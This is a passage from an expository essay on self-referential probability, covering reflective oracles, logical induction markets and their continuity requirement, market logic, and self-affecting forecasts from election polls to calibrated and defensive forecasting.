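With only two outputs, one cutoff determines the other, so this requirement was unnecessary. A 2016 definition by Jan Leike and colleagues let the oracle answer at random throughout the gap left by a program that may not stop. Wyeth and colleagues found this rule hard to extend to more outputs, so they returned to a single cutoff for each output.

The existence proof needs only a small change. eval(M) is now a list of probabilities that add up to 1, like a student's chances of the three grades, rather than one number. Each step of a program either leaves such a list unchanged or mixes two of them, and the mixture also adds up to 1. Kakutani's theorem therefore applies as before.

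The 2025 proof also explains why sequences are enough to check that the graph is closed, a detail Wyeth had pointed out in a comment on Fallenstein's post. Sequences are not always enough in an infinite-dimensional space, but they are here because there are only countably many programs and queries, so convergence can be defined by a distance.

A further change lets players have different sets of actions. Wyeth and colleagues use a single oracle that assigns a type to each output and makes the cutoffs within each type add up to 1. If a program gives an output of the wrong type, the oracle treats the program as if it had never stopped. Giving each player a separate oracle would not work directly, because the oracles would have to answer queries about one another.

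### Many oracles fit the definition

A serious objection to the definition is that it makes the oracle's answers consistent without determining them. For example, a program might send the query (M, 1/2) about itself and output the answer unchanged. If the oracle answers 1 with certainty, the program outputs 1 with certainty, and the answer is correct. Answering 0 with certainty is also correct, and so is a fair coin toss. The reflection principle allows the same three probabilities, 0, 1/2 and 1, for the sentence "this sentence is probable".

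Programs that never stop give the oracle even more freedom. Suppose a program takes the beginning of a sequence as its input, runs forever, and never queries the oracle. The oracle can assign any probabilities to the next symbol, because the program has no output to contradict them. Another program can read these probabilities from the oracle by repeated queries. So for any probability distribution over infinite sequences, however hard to compute, there is a reflective oracle from which a program can read it. No single oracle works for every distribution, because there are more distributions than programs.

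Consistency settles much about a reflective oracle but, as the objection says, not everything. All reflective oracles agree about programs that always stop and never consult the oracle, and about the contrary program, matching pennies and the prisoner's dilemma. They can disagree about programs that may never stop, and about programs like the drivers', whose behaviour depends on answers that more than one oracle can consistently give. Wyeth and colleagues proved that programs can sample from any probability distribution that an ordinary program can calculate to any required accuracy, whichever reflective oracle they use. They left open whether any other distributions can be sampled with every reflective oracle.

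One response is to choose an oracle that gives good results for the players. Suppose each of two players in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates with the same probability as the other. Every probability from 0 to 1 is then consistent, but both players do best if they always cooperate. Researchers have looked for "cooperative oracles", which choose outcomes that no participant could improve on without making another worse off. *Strategy nonconvexity induced by a choice of potential oracles* reports a proof that such oracles exist. But its method for building a reflective oracle that produces a given equilibrium relies on the assumption that the players' strategies vary continuously. The best strategy in matching pennies does not, because it jumps from all heads to all tails when the opponent's chance of heads passes 1/2.

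The choice of oracle matters most when agents do not share one. Suppose one driver's oracle has both drivers choosing action 1, while the other driver's oracle has both choosing action 0. Both oracles are consistent, and each driver takes the best action according to its own oracle, but the drivers choose different actions and crash. The theorem about Nash equilibria therefore requires all the players to consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for real people. They suggest it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. It is also easier to defend for a single agent that uses one oracle to predict both itself and its surroundings.

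## Logical induction and continuous bets

The existence proofs for the reflection principle and for reflective oracles do not calculate anything. *Logical Induction*, by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI, describes a program that calculates a new set of probabilities every day. Such a program cannot be coherent from the start, because it would have to give probability 1 to theorems it has not yet proved. *Logical Induction* therefore sets the weaker standard that nobody with limited computing time should be able to make unlimited money by betting against the program.

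### Sentences as shares

A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner sets a price for every sentence, equal to its probability for that sentence, and must buy or sell shares at that price.

Each trader is a program that produces a strategy every day. A strategy is a rule that gives the number of shares to buy in each sentence for any prices the reasoner might set. A negative number means a sale. For example, a trader might buy four shares in "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, sell three in "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents, and sell one in Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents, for a net cost of $2.47.

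To value a share in an unproved conjecture, we need to know which truth values are still possible. A separate program, the deductive process, keeps a growing list of proved sentences. On day n the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic provable in at most n characters. A plausible world on day n is any assignment of truth values that makes everything on the list true and obeys the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not". A plausible world may contain contradictions that nobody has found yet. A trader's cash and shares have a definite total value in each plausible world.

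A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all worlds plausible on each day, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A trader is efficient if it computes its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market, and a logical inductor is a computable market that meets this criterion.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5 by then. From that day on, every share it holds or buys earns a sure 50 cents, so its profit grows without limit.

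A trader can also profit from sentences that never appear on the list. Suppose arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. A trader who buys ten shares in φ at 20 cents and ten in ψ at 30 cents pays $5. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, at least one of φ and ψ is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. Bets like this push the prices towards coherence, and *Logical Induction* proves that the limiting prices are coherent.

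### Why orders must be continuous

The bookmaker who bet against the agent's credence in L could always win, because he bought when her price was 40p and sold when it was 60p. No market could meet the criterion if it had to hold against him. *Logical Induction* rules him out by requiring each order to be a continuous function of the prices.

Suppose a trader orders 10(0.7 − p) shares in a sentence with price p. It buys two shares at a price of 0.5 and sells one at 0.8. It does nothing at 0.7, so the market can neutralize it by choosing that price. In general, if a continuous trader buys at one price and sells at another, it does neither at some price in between.

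Now suppose a trader buys one share when p is below 0.5 and sells one when p is 0.5 or more. Its order jumps from 1 to −1 without passing through 0, so there is no neutral price.

This trader would make money on sentences like L. For each day n, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 0.5. If the price is below 0.5, the sentence is true, and the trader has paid less than 50 cents for a share worth a dollar. If the price is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false, and the trader has sold a worthless share for at least 50 cents. The prices are computable, so the deductive process eventually settles each of these sentences. If the trader waits for each bet to be settled before making the next, its gains grow without limit while it never risks more than 50 cents. No market could therefore meet the criterion if it covered this trader.

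To enforce continuity, *Logical Induction* requires traders to write their orders using only prices, rational numbers, addition, multiplication, the maximum of two quantities, and division by quantities kept at 1 or more. Every rule built this way is continuous. For example, a trader can buy whichever of φ and "not not φ" has the lower price and sell the other, in amounts equal to the difference between their prices.

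### The market maker's fixed point

The prices and the orders depend on each other. An algorithm called the market maker resolves this circularity for a single trader. Before setting any prices, it reads the trader's strategy for that day.

For a sentence with price p, let T(p) be the number of shares the trader would order. The market maker's price-adjustment map takes p to p + T(p), replacing any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. Fletcher (2017) explains in *Existence Proof of Logical Inductor* that the map raises the price if the trader would buy and lowers it if the trader would sell. The map adds a number of shares to a price, which is odd, but only its fixed points matter.

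For the trader that orders 10(0.7 − p) shares, the map takes p to 7 − 9p, cut off at 0 and 1. Its fixed point is 0.7, but repeated adjustment does not converge to it. From 0.6, the price goes to 1, then to 0, and alternates between the two forever.

If the strategy mentions k sentences, each order may depend on all k prices. The possible prices form a k-dimensional cube, which is compact and convex. The adjustment map is continuous because the orders are, so it has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem.

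At a fixed point, there are three possibilities for each sentence:

- The trader orders nothing, so it gains nothing.
- The trader buys. Its order would push the price up, so the price can stay fixed only if it is already 1. The trader pays $1 for a share worth at most $1.
- The trader sells. The price must then be 0, so the trader gives away shares for nothing.

The trader therefore cannot gain on any sentence, whether it is true or false, so the whole trade cannot make a profit in any world, even an inconsistent one. The market maker doesn't need to know which sentences are true.

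The proof for the reflection principle used a fixed point among coherent assignments. The cube includes incoherent prices, so here coherence has to come from the traders. *Counterfactual Induction Algorithm Sketch Fixpoint Proof* instead requires the prices in a related market to obey four logical axioms, including the law of excluded middle, from the start.

The exact fixed point may have irrational coordinates, so the market maker searches for rational prices close to it. On day n, it accepts prices at which the trade gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. The largest possible gain is a continuous function of the prices and is at most 0 at the fixed point, so all prices close enough to the fixed point pass this test, including some rational ones. The market maker tries finite lists of rational prices one by one until one passes. It can check each list in finite time because only the truth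 values of the k traded sentences matter, and these have at most 2ᵏ combinations.

For the trader above, a price of 0.69 is good enough on day 5. The trader buys a tenth of a share and gains 3.1 cents if the sentence is true, which is below the limit of 3.125 cents. On day 6 the limit is half as large, so 0.69 is no longer good enough, but 0.695 is. The limits for all days add up to $1, so the trader can never make more than that.

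This search always ends, but it may take far too long to be practical, as searches for fixed points often do.

### Combining all the traders

The market maker protects against one trader, but there are infinitely many efficient traders. *Logical Induction* combines them into a single trader that exploits the market if any of them does.

We first need a list of all efficient traders. No algorithm can decide in general whether a program runs in polynomial time, so we list pairs of a program and a polynomial. On day n, we run the program for at most the number of steps given by its polynomial. If it has not produced a valid strategy by then, the trader does nothing that day. The list contains every efficient trader and no others.

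The traders also need budgets, because one trader's unlimited losses could cancel another's unlimited gains. A subroutine gives a trader a budget of b dollars and scales down any order that could lose more than the remaining budget in some plausible world. If the trader could never lose b dollars, its orders do not change. An exploiting trader has limited losses by definition, so a large enough budget leaves its orders unchanged.

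The combined trader includes a copy of every trader with every whole-number budget. The k-th trader joins on day k, and its copy with a budget of b has its orders multiplied by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. These weights limit the copies' total losses to $2, so if one copy's gains had no limit, the combined trader's gains would have no limit either. But the market maker sets each day's prices so that the combined trader never makes more than $1. Therefore, no efficient trader exploits the market.

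This guarantee allows the market to lose a lot of money to any one trader. Suppose the tenth trader on the list needs a budget of $5, so its copy has a weight of 1/32,768. The combined trader gains at most $1 and the other copies lose at most $2, so the proof only limits this copy's gains to about $98,000 before weighting. The market may therefore take a very long time to correct a mistake that this trader has found. The criterion concerns only the long run. *Logical Induction* points out that we could ruin all of an inductor's prices on day 23 and it would still be a logical inductor.

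*Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* argues for a converse, that for every logical inductor, some market of traders produces exactly the same prices. If so, markets are a general way to represent logical inductors, not just a convenient way to construct one.

### Sentences about their own price

For each day n, let χₙ be a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 0.8. *Logical Induction* proves that the price of χₙ on day n converges to 0.8 as n grows, and that the same result holds if 0.8 is replaced by any other rational number strictly between 0 and 1.

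Two continuous traders show why. The first buys a full share in χₙ if the price is 0.79 or less, nothing if it is 0.8 or more, and a fraction of a share in between. Whenever it buys, the price is below 0.8, so the sentence is true and the trader gains more than 20 cents per share. The second sells nothing if the price is 0.8 or less, a full share if it is 0.81 or more, and a fraction in between. Whenever it sells, the price is above 0.8, so the sentence is false and the trader gains more than 80 cents per share. Both limit their risk by never having more than one unsettled share. If the price were below 0.79 or above 0.81 on infinitely many days, one of these traders would exploit the market. The same argument works for any narrower range around 0.8.

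Whether χₙ is true still depends on whether that day's price is below 0.8. A price of 0.7999 makes it true, and a price of exactly 0.8 or 0.8001 makes it false. A further theorem in *Logical Induction* implies that the proportion of true sentences so far keeps coming back arbitrarily close to 80%, and that if it converges at all, it converges to 80%. So the price is just below 0.8 on roughly four days in five, with no pattern that an efficient trader could use. The inductor treats its own prices much as it treats the distant digits of π. If those digits are too hard to predict, it learns to give a probability of about 10% to the claim that a particular digit is 7.

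A deterministic program computes a logical inductor's price, which is a definite rational number. The 80% describes how often, over many days, that price is below the threshold. In contrast, when faced with the same kind of self-reference, an ideal reasoner who satisfies the reflection principle is unsure of her exact credence, and a reflective oracle tosses a coin.

The price is also not even approximately a fixed point of the sentence's response map, which jumps at 0.8 and moves every input by at least 0.2. For example, if χₙ has a price of 0.7999, it is true, so the correct probability is 1. The market maker finds a fixed point of a different map, which depends on the traders' orders rather than on whether the sentence is true. The orders vary continuously with the price, even though the sentence's truth value does not. The inductor produces prices whose errors no efficient, continuous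 trader can exploit in the long run.

Once day n has passed, anyone with enough computing power can calculate that day's price exactly and see whether χₙ was true. The price of χₙ then moves towards 0 or 1. Similarly, the question from the friend with the brain scanner is hard only until 10 am. Before then, becoming confident that the claim is true is a reason to expect it to be false, and vice versa, so the probability keeps returning to about 80%.

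The criterion constrains the price of a truth-teller less. An example is a sentence stating that its own price today is at least 0.5. A price near 0 makes the sentence false, and a price near 1 makes it true, so traders can exploit neither. Different logical inductors can assign it different prices, depending on details such as the order in which they list the traders.

Liar-like sentences also show that an average of two logical inductors need not be a logical inductor, as Sam Eisenstat discusses in a comment on *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex*. Suppose one inductor prices a sentence about its own price at about 0.5, while another has enough computing power to work out that price and so prices the sentence near 0 or 1. The average is then about 0.25 when the sentence is false and 0.75 when it is true, so a trader can sell at the lower price, buy at the higher one, and profit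 every time. Eisenstat also asks whether the limits of logical inductors form a convex set. According to a reply to the comment, they do not, because there are only countably many inductors but uncountably many ways to mix two of them.

### What an inductor knows about its own prices

The traders that push the price of χₙ towards 0.8 use continuous thresholds instead of sharp tests. *Logical Induction* defines a continuous threshold for "x is greater than y" with a width δ > 0. Its value is 0 if x is at most y, (x − y)/δ if x is between y and y + δ, and 1 if x is greater than y + δ. With y = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, a price of 0.5 gives 0, a price of 0.503 gives 0.3, and any price from 0.51 up gives 1. The value is positive only if x is greater than y, but it is below 1 when x exceeds y by less than δ.

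A similar blur limits what the inductor can know about its present prices. Let φ₁, φ₂ and so on be a sequence of sentences that an efficient program can write down, and consider the claims "the price of φₙ on day n is between a and b". For any margins δₙ that an efficient program can list and that shrink to 0, there are error levels εₙ, also shrinking to 0, such that:

- if the price is inside the interval by more than δₙ, the inductor gives the claim a probability above 1 − εₙ;
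- if the price is outside the interval by more than δₙ, the inductor gives the claim a probability below εₙ.

If the price is within δₙ of an endpoint, the theorem does not apply. Suppose a is 0.7, b is 0.9, and the price of φₙ is always 0.72. Once δₙ is below 0.02, the inductor must assign a probability near 1 to the price being in the interval. If the price is always exactly 0.7, the theorem never applies, because the price is within δₙ of a however small δₙ becomes.

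The reflection principle of Christiano and his colleagues is stronger, because it requires an agent to be fully certain of every correct report with open endpoints, for every sentence, immediately. A logical inductor becomes only nearly certain, and only after it has learned the pattern. Nothing guarantees that it has a sensible opinion about its own price for a particular sentence on a particular day. The inductor can be computable because its self-knowledge is weaker in these ways.

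The inductor's expected value for its own current price of φₙ also gets closer and closer to that price. This resembles the earlier rule that replaces intervals with averages, but the inductor also estimates its prices to within a shrinking margin.

A sharp test would also fail in a rule for trusting later probabilities. Roughly, conditional on its later price for φ being above 0.95, a logical inductor now gives φ a probability of at least about 0.95. But suppose φ says that its own price on some later day will be below 0.5. If that price is 0.5 or more, φ is certainly false, so the inductor should not adopt the later price as its current conditional probability. *Logical Induction* therefore states the rule with a continuous threshold. Conditional on the later price being exactly 0.5, the inductor gives φ a probability near 0, but conditional only on the price being extremely close to 0.5,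 it gives φ a probability of about 0.5.

### Does continuity rule out good strategies?

The continuity condition protects the market by banning the traders who could beat it, which may seem unfair. A rule such as "buy below 0.9" is sensible, and a computer can compare two rational numbers exactly. *Logical Induction* interprets continuity as a limit on how precisely traders can see the prices, so that a small enough change in price makes almost no difference to what they do. But the prices are finite lists of rational numbers, so a program that can read them need not be limited in this way.

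A better defence is that a trader whose bets change steeply but continuously with the price can usually exploit the same patterns as one that switches abruptly at a threshold. Suppose the price of a sentence keeps swinging from below 0.4 to above 0.6 and back. An abrupt trader can buy one share below 0.4 and sell it above 0.6, gaining at least 20 cents per swing. A continuous trader can start buying at 0.45 and reach a full share at 0.4, then start selling at 0.55 and finish by 0.6. It gains at least 10 cents per swing, which still adds up without limit. *Logical Induction* uses a trader of this kind to prove that the price of every sentence converges.

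A ramp can fail if prices stay very close to the price where buying starts. Suppose the market prices each new theorem in some easily listed sequence just under 0.9, and the gap shrinks tenfold each day. A trader whose orders rise from nothing at 0.9 to a full share at 0.89 buys less each day, and its total purchases stay finite. But a trader whose orders rise from nothing at 0.95 to a full share at 0.94 buys a full share every day and gains about 10 cents on each, because the theorems are true.

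Moving the ramp does not help with χₙ, because the sentence's truth changes at exactly the same price as the sharp trader's order. A trader that also buys slightly above 0.8 buys some false sentences. Making the ramp steeper each day does not help either, because the market maker reads the strategy before setting the price and can choose a price on the ramp. The restriction therefore matters little for sentences that do not depend on current prices but a great deal for those that do, where no market could meet the criterion without some restriction. Some forecasting rules use the same idea, choosing predictions that pass every continuous test.

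### Set-valued bets and market logic

Another way to accommodate a sharp trader is to fill in the jump. *Logical Induction* suggests in passing that traders could submit set-valued strategies, which give a range of acceptable orders at some prices. A recent series of online posts on "market logic" builds a market on this idea, in which traders may use any set-valued strategy that meets the conditions of Kakutani's theorem.

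The trader that buys one share below 0.5 and sells one above it can then take part, as long as it accepts any order from −1 to 1 at exactly 0.5. That range includes 0, so 0.5 is a neutral price. The original trader, which continuity ruled out, would sell a share at 0.5 and profit if the sentence were true exactly when its own price is below 0.5. With the set-valued trader, the market sets the order at that price, and sets it to 0. Set-valued bets therefore allow exact thresholds, but the trader gives up control of its order at the threshold, where the original trader made its profit.

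The series also drops the assumption that each sentence is either true or false. *Logical Induction* makes this assumption about every plausible world, which is why the prices of a sentence and its negation end up adding to $1. *Market Logic II* notes that a betting argument for this law works only if the bet is certain to be resolved one way or the other. It considers goods that have a price between 0 and $1 but may never be settled, and examines which contracts a market maker could offer on them without risk.

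The negation of a good G is the contract a trader gets by betting against G, and it is worth $1 minus the price of G. Negating G twice gives back G. The contract "G or H" pays whichever of the two has the higher price, and "G and H" pays whichever has the lower. If G costs 30 cents, "G or not G" is worth 70 cents rather than $1, and "G and not G" is worth 30 cents rather than nothing. These two contracts take their classical values only when the price of G is $0 or $1.

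A second version of "or" adds the two prices and caps the sum at $1, so "G or not G" is always worth $1, but "G or G" is worth 60 cents when G costs 30 cents. A matching version of "and" makes "G and not G" worthless. *Market Logic II* tentatively interprets the result as a logic of vagueness, for ideas that nobody has yet made precise.

In this logic, the ordinary liar has an exact solution. A good worth the same as its own negation must have a price p with p = 1 − p, so it costs 50 cents. The response map is continuous because negation is. *Market Logic II* also allows contracts that pay out only if some price reaches a given level, such as 7 cents, and these make the response map discontinuous again. The post conjectures that its logical operations can approximate any contract of the kind it considers. But these operations are all continuous, so they can approximate a sharp threshold only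 with a ramp, and at prices on the ramp, the payout can be far from the sharp contract's.

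## Forecasts that change the outcome they predict

Sentences about their own prices are artificial, but published forecasts raise the same problem, and economists noticed it much earlier. Voters may act differently after reading polls, as may farmers after reading price forecasts. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing one can make it false. If a forecaster publishes a new figure that allows for the public's reaction, people react to that figure instead, and the corrections seem to have no end.

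### The election problem

Two papers from 1954 used Brouwer's theorem to answer this argument. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani considered the price of a commodity in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon considered election polls. Palacio-Vera (2023) describes their result in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* using a response map R, where R(P) is the outcome that follows a public prediction P. If R is continuous and its values stay within the range of possible predictions, at least one correct prediction exists.

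Suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Some voters like to help the underdog, so if a newspaper forecasts a share of p, she gets 0.7 − 0.3p. A forecast of 60% would be wrong, because she would then get 52%. The forecast is correct only if p = 0.7 − 0.3p, which makes p about 53.8%.

The philosopher Roger Buck took the theorem to be about publishing a series of corrected forecasts until they match the public's response. Such a series would settle here, with forecasts of 60%, 52%, 54.4%, 53.7% and so on. But Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that Buck had misunderstood them. A newspaper that knows R can solve the equation in private and publish once, even if voters react so strongly that a series of corrections would never settle. Kloeckner (2020), in *Cycles in synchronous iterative voting*, studied voters who keep adjusting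 their ballots to the previous result, and proved that the results can cycle and that these cycles can survive small changes in the voters' behaviour.

In practice, the newspaper also has to know R, which depends on how many people will believe the forecast. Suppose only half the voters believe it and the rest vote as if there were no forecast. The candidate's share is then 0.65 − 0.15p, and the correct forecast is about 56.5%. A newspaper that assumes everyone believes it will publish 53.8% and miss by three points. Palacio-Vera concludes that forecasters may never discover the correct prediction even when it exists.

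Palacio-Vera's model distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecast, a correct public forecast may be possible even where a correct private one is not, because the announcement determines what people do.

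Economists have disagreed about how widely the 1954 result applies. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, argued that most self-defeating public predictions have at least one correct alternative. But Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, had found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

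### Voters come in whole numbers

Karl Egil Aubert objected in 1982 that Simon could not validly use continuous variables. An electorate is finite, so its result changes in steps of at least one vote, and Brouwer's theorem covers only continuous maps. Simon replied, and returned to the question in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997). In 1998 John Barrow repeated the objection in a letter to *Times Higher Education*, after a reviewer of his book had said that it "completely misses the point".

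The objection is correct about exact forecasts. Suppose 1,000 people vote, and a forecast that the candidate will get a share p of the votes leads to an actual share of 0.7 − 0.3p, rounded to the nearest whole vote. A forecast of 538 votes leads to 538.6, which rounds to 539. A forecast of 539 leads to 538.3, which rounds to 538. No other whole number works, so every forecast is wrong. But these two are wrong by only one vote, and both predict the right winner.

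In general, if the response map for a single share drops across the diagonal, some forecast misses by at most about half the drop. When voters change their minds one at a time, each drop is one vote. A large drop requires many voters to switch at the same figure. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 voters abandon the candidate once the forecast reaches 50%, so that she gets 55% if the forecast is below 50% and 45% otherwise. Every forecast then misses by at least five points, and none predicts the right winner. The finite number of voters therefore matters much less than how many of them share a threshold.

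A newspaper can also avoid the steps by forecasting the candidate's chance of winning instead of her share. If voters decide independently, and each voter's chance of supporting her varies continuously with the forecast, her chance of winning does too. Brouwer's theorem then applies exactly, even with three voters.

### Judging a long run of forecasts

Testing a forecast of a 70% chance takes a long run of forecasts, because a single election cannot show whether it was right. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on about 70% of the days for which she says 70%, and likewise for every other percentage she uses. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, measure this with a calibration score, which is the gap between each forecast and the frequency of rain on the days she used it, averaged over all days. A score of 0 means perfect calibration.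 Suppose she says 70% on six days, three of them rainy, and 20% on four days, one of them rainy. The gaps are 0.2 and 0.05, so her score is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14.

Calibration lets people use a forecast without knowing how the forecaster works. A traveller who wants an umbrella whenever the chance of rain exceeds 70% can apply that rule in any city with calibrated forecasts. Foster and Hart describe a large online retailer whose old sales forecasts were not calibrated, so its buyers had learned to order more than the forecasts suggested. When a more accurate, calibrated model replaced the old one, the company lost money until the buyers noticed the change.

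David Oakes proved in 1985 that no deterministic forecasting rule is calibrated on every possible sequence of weather. Philip Dawid gave what has become the standard counterexample in a comment on Oakes's paper. In his example, it rains on exactly those days when the rule's forecast is below 50%. The frequency of rain is therefore 100% on days with forecasts below 50% and 0% on all other days. Each forecast misses the corresponding frequency by at least 50 percentage points, so the calibration score never falls below 0.5.

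This is the response map of Alice's promotion, repeated every day, except that the weather does not have to react to the forecasts. Once we fix a deterministic rule, we can work out its forecasts and write down the whole bad sequence in advance, so the rule fails even if the weather follows that sequence only by chance.

### Choosing the forecast at random

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can guarantee calibration, whatever outcomes occur, by choosing some forecasts at random. Foster and Hart describe a particularly simple way to do this.

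The forecaster uses only round figures, such as multiples of 10%. For each figure x she keeps a running total G(x), the number of rainy days on which she forecast x minus the number there should have been. If she has said 60% on 20 days and it rained on 15 of them, 12 should have been rainy, so G(0.6) = 3. If she has said 70% on 30 days and it rained on 20 of them, 21 should have been rainy, so G(0.7) = −1.

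If some figure has a total of exactly 0, she announces it. Otherwise she finds two neighbouring figures where the total changes from positive to negative. Such a pair must exist, because a forecast of 0% can only turn out too low and a forecast of 100% can only turn out too high. She then picks one of them at random, with probabilities that make the totals cancel on average. Here she announces 60% with probability 1/4 and 70% with probability 3/4, since 1/4 × 3 − 3/4 × 1 = 0.

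Let a be 1 if it rains and 0 if not, and let c be her forecast. The sum of the squared totals changes by 2G(c)(a − c), plus a term of at most 1 that becomes negligible over many days. If it rains, the average of G(c)(a − c) is 1/4 × 3 × 0.4 − 3/4 × 1 × 0.3 = 0.075, and it is the same if it stays dry. Rain would make the record at 60% worse and the record at 70% better, and a dry day would do the reverse, so the two effects nearly cancel. The remainder is proportional to the distance between the neighbouring figures. A slight variant of the procedure limits the long-run score to half that distance, or 0.05 for forecasts in multiples of 10%.

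The procedure only balances today's likely error against past errors. Foster and Hart remark that "forecasting" is a misnomer here, because the procedure is not designed to predict rain.

The guarantee also requires that the weather not depend on the figure the forecaster has just drawn, though it may depend on her method and her whole record. If it rains whenever the published figure is below 50%, Dawid's construction works against random forecasts too. Randomizing therefore doesn't solve the election problem, because voters see the figure before they act.

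### Softening the test

The calibration score treats forecasts of 69.9% and 70% as separate. Foster and Hart replace it with a score that varies continuously with the forecast. Suppose we sort days into bins centred on 40%, 50%, 60% and so on, and count a day with a forecast of 47% as three-tenths of a day in the 40% bin and seven-tenths in the 50% bin. A small change in a forecast then only slightly changes how its error is divided between the bins. A deterministic rule is continuously calibrated if the average error goes to zero in the long run for every continuous way of dividing the days. Continuous calibration implies two earlier conditions of the same kind, weak calibration and smooth calibration.

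Deterministic rules can meet this standard on every sequence. Against Dawid's construction, such a rule's forecasts approach 50%, some just below and some at or just above. It rains after the lower forecasts and stays dry after the others. The original score evaluates the two groups separately and gives errors of about 0.5, but a continuous score groups nearly all the forecasts together, and it rains on about half of those days. A logical inductor's prices for sentences about those same prices behave the same way.

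Softening the test loses little for most practical purposes, since hardly anyone needs to act very differently on forecasts of 49.9% and 50.1%. It also lets the forecaster publish her forecast before the event. The forecast follows from the record, so anyone could work it out beforehand, and the guarantee already covers outcomes that depend on it. Foster and Hart call such forecasts "leaky" because they stay calibrated even if they leak before the event.

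### Defensive forecasting

In *Defensive Forecasting*, Vovk, Takemura and Shafer reach a similar result through betting. Before each forecast, a bettor announces a continuous function S. Like a trader in logical induction, he buys S(p) shares in the event at a price of p if the forecast is p, or sells shares if S(p) is negative. He gains S(p)(y − p), where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

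The forecaster protects herself as the market maker does, but she solves only a single equation, S(p) = 0. If she announces a solution, the bettor does not trade. If there is no solution, she announces 1 when S is positive everywhere and 0 when S is negative everywhere. In all three cases the bettor's capital cannot grow, however the outcomes depend on the forecasts.

This is useful because a betting strategy can test the forecasts. Suppose a bettor stakes 5% of his capital on rain when the forecast is near 70%, and less as the forecast moves away from 70%. If the frequency of rain on those days exceeds the average forecast by more than five percentage points, his capital grows exponentially. A forecaster who keeps the bettor's capital from growing must therefore avoid that error.

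She can guard against many such bettors at once by treating them as a single bettor. Suppose we divide the scale into ten overlapping ranges with soft edges, and assign each range one bettor who bets on rain and one who bets against it. Each of the twenty starts with 1/20 of a common fund. The fund never grows, so no bettor can multiply his starting money more than twentyfold. An inequality in Vovk and colleagues then implies that after the equivalent of 6,000 full days in one range, the average error there is at most 0.06.

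In a simplified version called K29, the forecaster chooses a p at which her past errors add up to 0, after giving more weight to errors made at forecasts similar to p. Vovk and colleagues tried it on 1,000 random bits, followed by 1,000 zeros and 1,000 ones, halving the interval ten times to find each forecast. On the random bits, its forecasts were almost the same as those of a standard rule based on the frequency of ones so far. The forecasts fell fairly quickly when the zeros began. When the ones began, they rose but paused near 0.5.

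How good the forecasts are depends on which bets they have to withstand. If the bettor tests only whether the forecasts are right on average over all days, the forecaster can say 100% whenever there have been more rainy days than her forecasts add up to, and 0% whenever there have been fewer. The sum of her forecasts then never differs from the number of rainy days by more than one, but she may be completely wrong on most days.

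*Defensive forecasting for linear protocols*, by Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues, showed that the method also works for more than two outcomes. *Predictions as statements and decisions* gives a more general version, which Akimichi Takemura first obtained in 2004. This version weakens the continuity condition by letting the bettor's gain jump as the forecast changes, provided that the gain at the jump is no higher than the gains it approaches from nearby forecasts.

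### Minimax or a fixed point

Foster and Hart distinguish forecasting procedures by the theorem they depend on. Randomized procedures for the original score need only the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928 for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Here the players are the forecaster and the weather. If the forecaster knew today's chance of rain, she could announce the nearest round figure and expect almost no harm to her score. The minimax theorem then guarantees a single way of randomizing her forecast that works whatever the chance of rain. Deterministic procedures for the continuous score need a single forecast that works against every outcome, and Brouwer's theorem guarantees that one exists.

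For rain, halving an interval is enough to find that forecast, but with many possible outcomes a fixed point is generally harder to calculate than a minimax solution. Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, connects the two approaches by averaging the bettor's orders over nearby forecasts to make them continuous. For example, the sharp trader buys one share when the forecast is below 0.5 and sells one when it is 0.5 or higher. The average of his orders over all forecasts within 0.01 of p varies continuously with p and equals 0 at 0.5. The forecaster then draws her forecast at random between 0.49 and 0.51. The trader buys half the time at an average price of 0.495 and sells half the time at an average price of 0.505, so he gains only 0.005 on average, whatever the outcome. Vovk also shows that with two possible outcomes, the forecaster never needs to randomize between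 more than two forecasts.

In repeated games, the two methods lead to different equilibria. If players use randomized, calibrated forecasts of one another's moves and respond as well as they can, their play over time approaches a correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no player gains by departing from a shared pattern of play, which may depend on a common signal such as a traffic light. If players instead use deterministic, continuously calibrated forecasts, they play close to a Nash equilibrium in most rounds.

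### When the forecast passes the tests

In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) uses these methods to show how to find a correct public forecast without knowing how people will react to it, a question the 1954 papers left open.

Suppose a doctor uses a patient's age and smoking history, x, to announce a probability p of heart disease. The announcement affects treatment and habits, and so affects the outcome y. A test is a function c(x, p) that gives each case a weight. The forecasts pass the test to within ε if the average of c(x, p)(y − p) lies between −ε and ε. If the weight is 1 for everyone, the test checks only that the average forecast matches the average outcome. If it is 1 for smokers and 0 for others, the test checks this among smokers. Forecasts that pass every test in a chosen class are performatively multicalibrated.

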